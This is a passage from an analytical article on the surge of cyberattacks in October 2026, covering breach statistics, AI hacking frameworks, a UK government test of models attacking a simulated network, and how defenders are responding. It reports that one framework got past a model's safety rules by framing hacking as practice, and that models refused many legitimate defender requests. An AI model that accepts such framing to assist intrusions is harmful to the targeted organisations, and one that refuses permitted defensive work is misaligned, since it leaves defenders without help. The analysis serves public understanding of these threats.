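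Double reporting probably explains some of the October jump, but is unlikely to explain all of it. Reports of leaks affecting more than a million people also rose, from five in September to 22 in 16 days of October, and most small customers of a cloud provider don't hold that many records. MM Research Institute, a Japanese research company, also found that breaches at providers numbered fewer than ten a month until the summer, then surged starting in October. Attackers seem to have broken into more companies, and to have chosen ones whose breaches affect many others.

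The totals are also too low because they exclude most financial and telecoms companies, as well as government bodies. Other Japanese counts also show that 2026 was bad. Japan's National Cybersecurity Office said on 26 October that leaks from cyberattacks had increased greatly during the year, including those of a million records or more, ScanNetSecurity reported. Leaks at listed companies had also reached a record by the end of October, according to a Tokyo Shoko Research survey covered in ScanNetSecurity's *上場企業の個人情報漏えい事故 過去最多更新* (2026). The survey counts data that companies simply lost as well as data leaked through hacking.

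### Counts from trackers, security firms and insurers

Outside Japan, the increase looks smaller and less even. Passeri's total of 438 was well over twice the 182 incidents in Hackmageddon's *September 2026 Cyber Attacks Statistics* (2026). But he classed about 74% of September's incidents as cybercrime and only 44% of October's, so cybercrime rose by 44%, from about 134 incidents to 193, while everything else rose from about 48 to 245. He couldn't determine a motive for nearly half of October's incidents, perhaps because they were too recent for anyone to know much about them, or because he was picking up vaguer reports than before.

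A 44% rise in cybercrime between September and October isn't that unusual either. NCC Group's *Monthly Threat Pulse Review of October 2025* (2025) recorded a 41% rise in ransomware attacks between the same two months a year earlier. NCC Group expects criminals to be busiest in the last quarter, when people shop for Black Friday and Christmas. Comparing October with the previous October avoids most of this seasonal effect.

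Reuters did this, where it could, in a survey of 16 security, technology and insurance firms, which appeared in *Overwhelmed Cyber Firms Turn Away Hack Victims as AI-Powered Attacks Surge* (Claims Journal, 2026). Several of the firms gave figures for the incidents they handled:

| Firm | October 2026 | Compared with |
|---|---|---|
| Sygnia | Tripled | October 2025 |
| Cisco | More than doubled | 2026 average |
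| Kroll | Up 72% | October 2025 |
| LevelBlue | Up 60% | October 2025 |
| Rapid7 | Up 41% | October 2025 |
| Booz Allen Hamilton | Up 27% | October 2025 |
| Sophos | Flat | October 2025 |
| Huntress | Flat | October 2025 |

Seven firms in the table compared October with the same month of 2025, and the median figure was Rapid7's 41% increase. That is large, but far smaller than the Japanese increase. Rapid7's Christiaan Beek told Reuters that the extra cases were mostly minor and that the number of severe incidents had stayed level. He was wary of the idea that hackers with AI were overwhelming defenders.

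Incident response firms have a fixed number of staff, so even a moderate rise in attacks can force them to turn victims away. A team that can handle 100 cases a month and usually gets 90 turns nobody away. If its cases rise by 41%, it gets 127 and has to refuse 27. Sygnia rejected as many victims on 29 October alone as it had from January to June. *How to Tell a Bad Month from a Lasting Change in Risk* (Gittis, 2026), a piece for eSecurity Planet, said that October and November had felt like a breaking point to many in the industry. A moderate rise in attacks could be enough to produce that feeling.

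When firms turn victims away, the number of requests also overstates the number of breaches, because a victim refused by three firms before a fourth accepts has made four requests about one breach. Wiz's threefold rise in requests to investigate suspected breaches may partly reflect these repeat requests, along with requests from customers who were worried by the news but had not been breached. SentinelOne handled more incidents in October than in any earlier month, but this is weak evidence of a worldwide record, since a growing company will often break its own.

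Some criminals were short of staff too. Sygnia's chief executive said that when one American victim tried to pay its ransom, the gang said it was too busy and asked the company to wait.

The year had been getting worse before October. *Timeline of major 2026 cyberattacks as threats surge* (Stevenson, 2026) reports that by 30 September CISA had added 246 flaws to its catalogue of exploited vulnerabilities, one more than in all of 2025. The insurer Travelers counted 7,561 organisations on ransomware gangs' leak sites in the first nine months, around 40% more than a year earlier. A rise of 41% in October is roughly in line with that trend. Cisco's figure is the best sign in the table that October itself stood out, because Cisco compared October with the rest of 2026.

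Stevenson also reported two figures that are easy to misread. The average organisation faced 2,550 attempted attacks a week in October, up 32% from a year earlier, according to the security company Check Point, but many of these were automated scans. US authorities published 16% fewer breach reports in the first half of 2026 than in the first half of 2025, but this figure doesn't cover October, and only 21 states publish the reports they receive.

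The American reports can understate how many organisations an attack affected. A breach of Canvas, a teaching platform that more than 8,000 institutions use, led to just 15 public filings. In Japan, the same attack might have counted as thousands of reports.

Insurers will eventually have figures for October's losses, but these won't settle the question either. Milad Morgan of Atlas Risk Partners told Stevenson that a higher total can come from bigger individual losses or more businesses buying insurance, without any increase in attacks.

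### How the name and late reports affect the counts

Once a month has a name, people notice more of the incidents in it. A break-in at a medium-sized company on 5 October might get a paragraph in a local newspaper. By 28 October, reporters could present a similar break-in as part of Black October, and people keeping lists of incidents would be looking for it. Ryan O'Ramsay Barrett, who runs a security consultancy, told Stevenson that the public can count only "what gets disclosed", and that better detection, disclosure rules and insurance requirements all make more incidents public.

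This is a serious problem for Passeri's count and the list of 129, which both depend on incidents becoming public. But it can't explain the Japanese jump, because the commission's count stopped on 16 October, six days before the name appeared in print. The count also stopped before the PHP patch, and a day before Amazon saw the first attempts to use those flaws. So the Japanese jump, which is the strongest evidence that October was unusual, has little to do with the event that made the month famous.

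Late reports, like those of the Homeland Security and Belarusian attacks, can also make a month look worse than it was. The Daily Dot mentioned another case, in which attackers tampered with the update servers of the backup program AOMEI Backupper between April and July. Suppose attackers break into 100 companies every month, but 40 of the September cases become public only in October. If all the October cases become public immediately, the number of reported cases rises from 60 in September to 140 in October, while the number of attacks stays the same.

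The Japanese reports have the same problem. The reporting deadline is counted from when a company discovers a breach, which may be months after the attackers got in. News of other companies' leaks may also lead a company to check its own systems and find an old intrusion.

Delays in discovery also leave some October attacks uncounted. Investigators have had years to find the attacks of 2017 but only about six weeks to find those of October 2026, so counts by date of attack will understate October relative to older months for some time. Nobody can yet say whether October had more successful attacks than any earlier month.

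### October against the earlier peaks

The usual candidates for the worst month include the months of the Heartbleed, Shellshock and Log4Shell flaws, the WannaCry and NotPetya attacks, and the CrowdStrike outage. Shellshock affected Bash, a program that runs typed commands. WannaCry was ransomware that spread between computers by itself, and NotPetya was data-destroying malware disguised as ransomware. The CrowdStrike outage was caused by a faulty update the company sent its customers, not by an attack.

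| Event | Reach | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|
| Heartbleed, April 2014 | About 500,000 secure websites | Perhaps $500 million |
| Shellshock, September 2014 | Most Linux and Mac computers had Bash | No accepted total |
| WannaCry, May 2017 | More than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries | Up to $4 billion |
| NotPetya, June 2017 | Large companies worldwide, first through Ukrainian tax software | About $10 billion |
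| Log4Shell, December 2021 | Hundreds of millions of devices | No accepted total |
| CrowdStrike outage, July 2024 | 8.5 million Windows computers | $5.4 billion for the largest US companies |
| October 2026 | 22.6 million PHP installations that may have had the flaws | $6.3 billion from Binance, nearly half of it later frozen or intercepted; other costs unknown |

These estimates are rough, and they measure different things. The NotPetya figure comes from the White House. The CrowdStrike figure comes from the insurance analysts Parametrix and covers only large US companies. For WannaCry, reach means the number of machines infected, not the number vulnerable.

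Log4Shell was more severe than the PHP flaws if ease of attack counts. It scored the maximum of 10 for severity, against 9.2 for PHP, and an attacker could often trigger it by typing a short line of text into a form. Meltdown and Spectre, disclosed in January 2018, had a wider reach than Log4Shell or the PHP flaws because they affected most of the processors in use, but few known attacks followed. October 2026 may still hold the record for the number of serious flaws in basic internet software that came to light in a single month, but nobody seems to have checked by applying one definition of "serious" to every earlier month.

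October 2026 was the worst month on record for cryptocurrency theft, but NotPetya cost more than Binance lost, even before adjusting for inflation. October's total cost would exceed NotPetya's only if the other incidents and the cleanup added several billion dollars to Binance's loss. That is possible, since many companies haven't finished counting their losses, but no published figure is close to that amount.

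**People affected.** Japan's commission put the total from April to mid-October at about 260 million. Xinhua's *Personal data of cumulative 260 mln people compromised in Japan since April* (2026) explains that this counts people again each time one of their records leaks, so the total can be about twice the country's population. The commission didn't publish October's share, but its size bands give a minimum. In the first 16 days of October, four reports each covered more than 10 million people, another 18 more than 1 million and another 23 more than 100,000, which adds up to at least 60 million.

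Sources disagree even about which Japanese leak was the month's largest. 東郷 (2026), in the monthly column *今日もどこかで情報漏えい* (roughly, "Another data leak somewhere today"), names the one at the image-sharing service Gyazo, which involved about 23.6 million users' data. But the list that Mark copied gives 27 million accounts for the retailer Muji, which had announced only a possible leak. Attackers' own claims are even less reliable. Those behind the Canvas breach said it exposed 275 million people, but public filings confirm about 18,400.

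All of these were far smaller than the theft of data on all three billion Yahoo accounts. That theft happened in August 2013, but Yahoo didn't disclose it until December 2016 and didn't give the full number until October 2017. Any of those three months could be considered the worst on this measure, depending on which date is used.

October 2026 caused much less physical disruption than some earlier incidents. WannaCry led British hospitals to cancel an estimated 19,000 appointments. NotPetya stopped work at several of the shipping company Maersk's port terminals, and airlines cancelled more than 5,000 flights on the first day of the CrowdStrike outage. Most of the government websites that closed in October were taken down as a precaution. The worst case on the list of 129 is the takeover of the air-raid apps, which sent fake nuclear and chemical warnings to phones in Kyiv and set off a false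 radiation alarm from street loudspeakers in one region. People could die if the attack leads them to ignore real warnings.

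## Whether the attacks continued after October

Attacks continued through November, and governments became much more willing to say that AI was involved. In the two weeks before 5 December, cyber agencies in Britain, the United States, Canada, Switzerland, Italy and Germany all described attackers who use AI agents to break into networks. Most of what they described had little to do with PHP.

### Old weaknesses, found faster

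The agencies call the attackers' tools "agentic offensive frameworks", which connect an AI model to ordinary hacking programs. A person gives the framework a target and a goal, and the model picks a program, runs it and uses the result to choose what to try next. Some of these frameworks began as tools for red teams. The best known is Artex.

Otto (2026), in *AI hacking frameworks are speeding up cyberattacks*, described a campaign observed by Italy's cybersecurity agency that used six agents. One assigned tasks and checked the results, while the other five mapped targets, found flaws, broke in and kept their access. They used each compromised machine to reach others that weren't directly connected to the internet. The framework instructed its model to treat hacking tasks as practice exercises, which got around the model's safety rules.

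On 24 November Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) announced that it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September (Alexander Martin, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, 2026). The attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent. Attackers were running the frameworks on cheap open models, or on better models accessed through illegal resellers. But none of the weaknesses they exploited was new, and the NCSC thought good security practice would have prevented nearly all of the attacks it saw.

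That is less reassuring than it sounds, because many organisations have neglected good practice for years and got away with it. Suppose one organisation in 100 has left a password where outsiders can find it. A gang that can examine 200 organisations a month will find two. If AI agents let it examine 20,000, it will find 200, even though the organisations are no more careless than before.

Mowshowitz made the same argument about neglected bugs. The NCSC's version is mostly about forgotten keys and badly protected services. These are easier to fix in that the owner doesn't need a maintainer's patch or an embargo. But they are harder in that every organisation has to find its own forgotten keys, while one PHP update can protect millions of sites.

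The weaknesses are usually old, but there may be exceptions. Greig (2026), in *CISA responding to ‘numerous’ AI attacks on federal, state agencies*, mentioned an Amazon report that Chinese hackers had used a framework called Cairn to find an apparent zero-day while breaking into universities in Asia. If the report is right, the frameworks can already do more than repeat known methods, at least when skilled hackers use them.

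Unskilled people seem to be having some trouble using the frameworks. Ian Gray of the security firm Flashpoint told Otto that the frameworks are free but that criminals are still working out how to run them. On Russian-language forums, people were asking for tutors and offering to work for nothing to learn. Gray was watching for services that run the attack for a fee, as already happened with ransomware. His account fits poorly with Smith's claim that there is "no barrier to cybercrime", though the barrier Gray describes is low.

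### How large the rise was

The British statements are a little hard to reconcile. On 22 September, Martin (2026) wrote in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* that software makers were issuing patches at record rates but nobody had observed a comparable rise in attacks. On 3 November, British experts still hadn't seen a matching rise in exploitation, according to Martin (2026) in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*. Three weeks later, the NCSC dated a marked rise to September.

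The agency may have learned of the autumn's attacks late. The earlier and later statements could also all be true, because they measure different things. The earlier ones compared attacks with the large number of newly discovered flaws, and the later one counted attacks in which AI helped. If a gang that used to work by hand switches to Artex and breaks into the same number of companies, the number of AI-assisted attacks rises but the total number of attacks doesn't.

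American officials gave no total either. CISA's *Defending Against Malicious Use of Agentic Offensive Frameworks* (2026), published at the start of December, refers to "numerous" incidents at federal agencies, state and local governments and operators of critical infrastructure. A spokesperson wouldn't tell Greig how many federal agencies were affected. Greig also cited incident response firms that had seen between 30% and 100% more breaches "over the last month" than a year earlier. But those figures come from the Reuters survey, which made its comparisons for October, so they don't show whether November was better or worse.

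The individual cases are better evidence that attacks continued. The attack that spread through Japan's KARTE service happened in November. Greig listed recent disclosures by the US departments of Defense, Treasury, Transportation, Justice and Agriculture, the CIA, the federal courts and the FBI. A recent disclosure can concern an older attack, though. Whittaker was already writing about a breach of Pentagon personnel records on 7 October, and that seems to be one of the items on Greig's list. Otto reported that investigators or officials had linked the breaches at the CIA, the Treasury and the College Board, an American education nonprofit, to AI frameworks. The other breaches on Greig's list could be ordinary break-ins.

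October's toll kept growing as well. On 2 November Cimpanu reported that the malicious Claude Code extension had put backdoors on 5,000 systems.

By the end of November, some people were using "Black October" to mean the AI attacks themselves. The News International's *Cyber firms turn away hack victims as AI-powered attacks surge* (2026) defined it as a surge of breaches linked to automated AI hacking tools. That definition fits the government warnings in November fairly well, but not the eMudhra keys, the Homeland Security leak or most of the other incidents that gave October its name.

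### Warnings about critical infrastructure

On 5 December the FBI warned that attackers had been running AI-enabled campaigns against "multiple critical infrastructure sectors" since at least October. This passage of the FBI's *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government* (2026) names only government and law enforcement. American officials count government as critical infrastructure, along with power stations and waterworks. "Super intelligence" in the title means AI, because an executive order requires federal agencies to use that term, as Skinner explained in *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government* (2026).

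A Hackening of the kind people predicted would mean attackers regularly stopping services that people depend on. Several events in November came near to this without clearly being examples of it:

- Widespread outages affected Microsoft's platforms and several US agencies, including the NSA. Officials put most of them down to technical faults, Skinner reported, though the Department of Agriculture did report a security incident.
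- Japan's power company JERA announced that it had been hacked. A break-in at a power company's offices doesn't have to affect its power stations, which often run on separate networks.
- The British government took some services offline on 27 November after a "cyber incident".
- Canada warned on 30 November that it might temporarily close some public web pages and services while it installed patches, after finding AI agents at work in its systems.

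In the British and Canadian cases, the owners, not the attackers, switched services off or prepared to. This matters for the forecast because an owner who closes a service can usually reopen it in hours or days, whereas a victim of a wiper may have to rebuild everything. It makes little difference to someone trying to use a government service that day.

### What the strongest models can do in a test

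The attackers in these reports mostly used models weaker than the best ones. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, has tried to measure what the best models can do. On 1 December it published results from Zero Energy, a simulated company network that is the hardest such test it has built.

AISI spent five months on the network, with help from the security firm SpecterOps. In its earlier simulations, it had planted a weak route for models to find. According to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), this network had no planted route, so a model had to find one the designers hadn't intended.

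Here are the results, with median times and costs from Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*:

| OpenAI model | Completed runs that succeeded | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

The five hours in Constantin's headline was GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run. Twelve successes in a row is a small sample, but a model with a 78% success rate would have only about a 1 in 20 chance of achieving it, so the true rate on this network is probably above 78%. GPT-5.6 Sol, which failed, is the model Calif had used on PHP only four months earlier.

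The conditions favoured the models, though. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) describes those conditions carefully. AISI switched off the safeguards that normally make the models refuse such work. A setup error also gave the models more access to internal systems than AISI had intended, as if they were intruders who already had a foothold, although they still had no passwords. So the test is much better evidence of how well the models can move through a network than of how well they can get into one from outside. AISI plans to test the two separately in the next version.

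The network also had automatic defences but no security staff watching it, so a model could generate conspicuous activity without anyone noticing. This matters because the NCSC considers today's frameworks easy to detect. Some attackers don't hide the name of their tool, and the FBI has seen the label "artex-auth-pentest" in the information their software sends with its requests.

Stealth is also where the models seem to have improved least. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by Irregular, a company that evaluates models' hacking abilities, gives GPT-6 Astra 52% on tasks about evading detection, against 51% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The score for finding and exploiting flaws rose from 85% to 100%. Irregular also found that GPT-6 Astra couldn't break into "fully hardened targets". This doesn't necessarily contradict AISI's result, since the two organisations built different targets and AISI's models had the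 accidental head start.

But speed can partly make up for a lack of stealth. Suppose a company's staff have a 10% chance of noticing an intruder in any given hour. An intruder who needs 42.6 hours, GPT-6 Astra's median, would go unnoticed about 1% of the time, while one who is no stealthier but needs only 15.4 hours would go unnoticed about 20% of the time. At $168 a run, each undetected success would cost about $840, a small fraction of a typical ransom. The 10% is invented, and a good security team may do much better, but a small company with nobody on duty at night is much closer to AISI's conditions.

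AISI calls its results "a floor, not a ceiling" because more time or better instructions might get more out of the models. Ordinary criminals probably can't match those results this year, though, because OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra with tighter safeguards than the version AISI tested, and gives the more permissive version only to approved security users. How long that protects anyone depends on when a model of similar ability becomes available for download.

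Matthew Prince, Cloudflare's chief executive, has warned that advances in AI could also threaten the internet's encryption standards, Skinner reported. US agencies saw no "immediate and widespread threat" but urged organisations to move to stronger standards sooner.

### What defenders are changing

The NCSC responded to AISI's test the same day with *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response*, addressed to every organisation. KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* summarises the advice as exposing less to the internet and installing patches within hours.

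Patching within hours would remove most of the time attackers have to study a fix and exploit the flaw. This is difficult because there are so many patches. The NCSC's chief executive, Richard Horne, noted that the Linux kernel project alone had patched more than 1,000 vulnerabilities in October, or over 30 a day. Most are probably minor, but somebody has to work out which ones aren't, and hurried updates can cause outages.

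The FBI advises defenders to start with flaws that lie on a path to their most important systems, rather than simply working down a list in order of severity, because AI-driven attackers often combine several small mistakes to gain full control. This is sensible, and it would have moved flaws like Fragnesia up the list before anyone used them against firewalls. When nobody can patch a system promptly, CISA advises protecting it some other way or considering removing it.

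Defenders also need to react faster once someone is inside. In cases Canadian officials dealt with, attackers went from choosing a target to holding privileged access to its cloud systems in less than three hours. A team that reads its alerts the next morning will be far too late. The FBI recommends automatically revoking stolen passwords and cutting off affected machines, with staff reviewing the decision afterwards. False alarms will then sometimes lock out an innocent employee or stop a working server.

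The risk of causing an outage helps to explain why the NCSC's Dave Chismon expects AI to help attackers more than defenders, at least in the short term. He thought ideas for autonomous AI defence weren't yet mature enough to rely on. A defender's agent that crashes a server causes the outage it was meant to prevent, while an attacker only loses one target. Revoking a stolen password is simpler and doesn't need AI.

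Defenders can use AI much more freely for work that people can check before it goes live, such as the Internet Archive's overnight repair, provided the models don't refuse. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported in August that the models were refusing requests from many defenders, because a request to test a flaw looks much the same whoever sends it. OpenAI responded with GPT-5.6-Cyber, a more permissive model for defenders it had vetted. Vetting helps large security firms first, and a volunteer who maintains a small library may never apply.

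Maintainers are still the weakest part of the defence. The PHP project's move to majority decisions costs nothing and should prevent another two-year argument over a fix, but it doesn't add anyone to write fixes or sort through about seven security reports a week. Whittaker complained that the technology giants don't pay or donate in proportion to their use of PHP. Free access to AI models is useful to such a project, but it also produces more reports. Paying two or three more engineers would probably help PHP more, at a tiny fraction of what companies spent on the emergency in October.

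Disclosure has changed less. OpenAI's plan to let maintainers decide who hears of a flaw first does not address rumours like the one that led Lorenc's team to the PHP flaws. Shorter embargoes would help, but they require faster fixes, which require more maintainers. Officials are also trying to hear about attacks sooner. *US agencies issue guidance on agentic offensive frameworks* (Zurier, 2026) describes Countershift, a six-step FBI campaign that includes reporting.

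### What should be visible in 2027

The conference prediction covers April to October 2027, so if it is right, some signs should appear by the spring.

The number of large breaches should be well above October's. If Japan's reports of leaks affecting more than a million people fall back to September's level of about five a month, October was probably a spike.

CISA's catalogue of exploited vulnerabilities would test Mowshowitz's specific claim about neglected bugs. The agency was adding about 27 flaws a month before October. If AI is making old bugs dangerous, that rate should climb steeply. If breaches multiply but the catalogue grows no faster, attackers are mostly getting in through passwords and careless settings, as the NCSC found in November. Attacks would have increased in either case, but better patching would do less to stop them in the second.

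It should also be clear by then whether ordinary criminals have anything like Astra. According to Azhar, GLM 5.3 took about four months to nearly catch up with Claude Mythos. If the delay is the same for GPT-6.2 Astra, which was released in mid-November, another model would nearly match it by mid-March. One precedent is a weak basis for a date, but somebody could run such a model on Zero Energy to see whether it has caught up. Claudia Plattner, who heads Germany's Federal Office for Information Security, warned of "an avalanche of new cyberattacks" if autonomous attacks become available at bargain prices. The pay-per-use services that Gray is watching for would be an early sign that this is happening.

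If the people at the conference are right, the evidence should be obvious by October 2027, even to people who never read security news. Attacks, rather than precautionary shutdowns by owners, would be interrupting payments, hospitals or utilities often enough for people to plan around it. Even several times as many breaches of the kind seen in November wouldn't amount to that. The NCSC's *Cyber chief*, from November 2026, makes a more modest forecast, that Britain will face AI-powered attacks on critical infrastructure within two years. If the internet is still in normal use after October 2027, the people at the conference will have been wrong about the date, and the NCSC's forecast will have another year to run.
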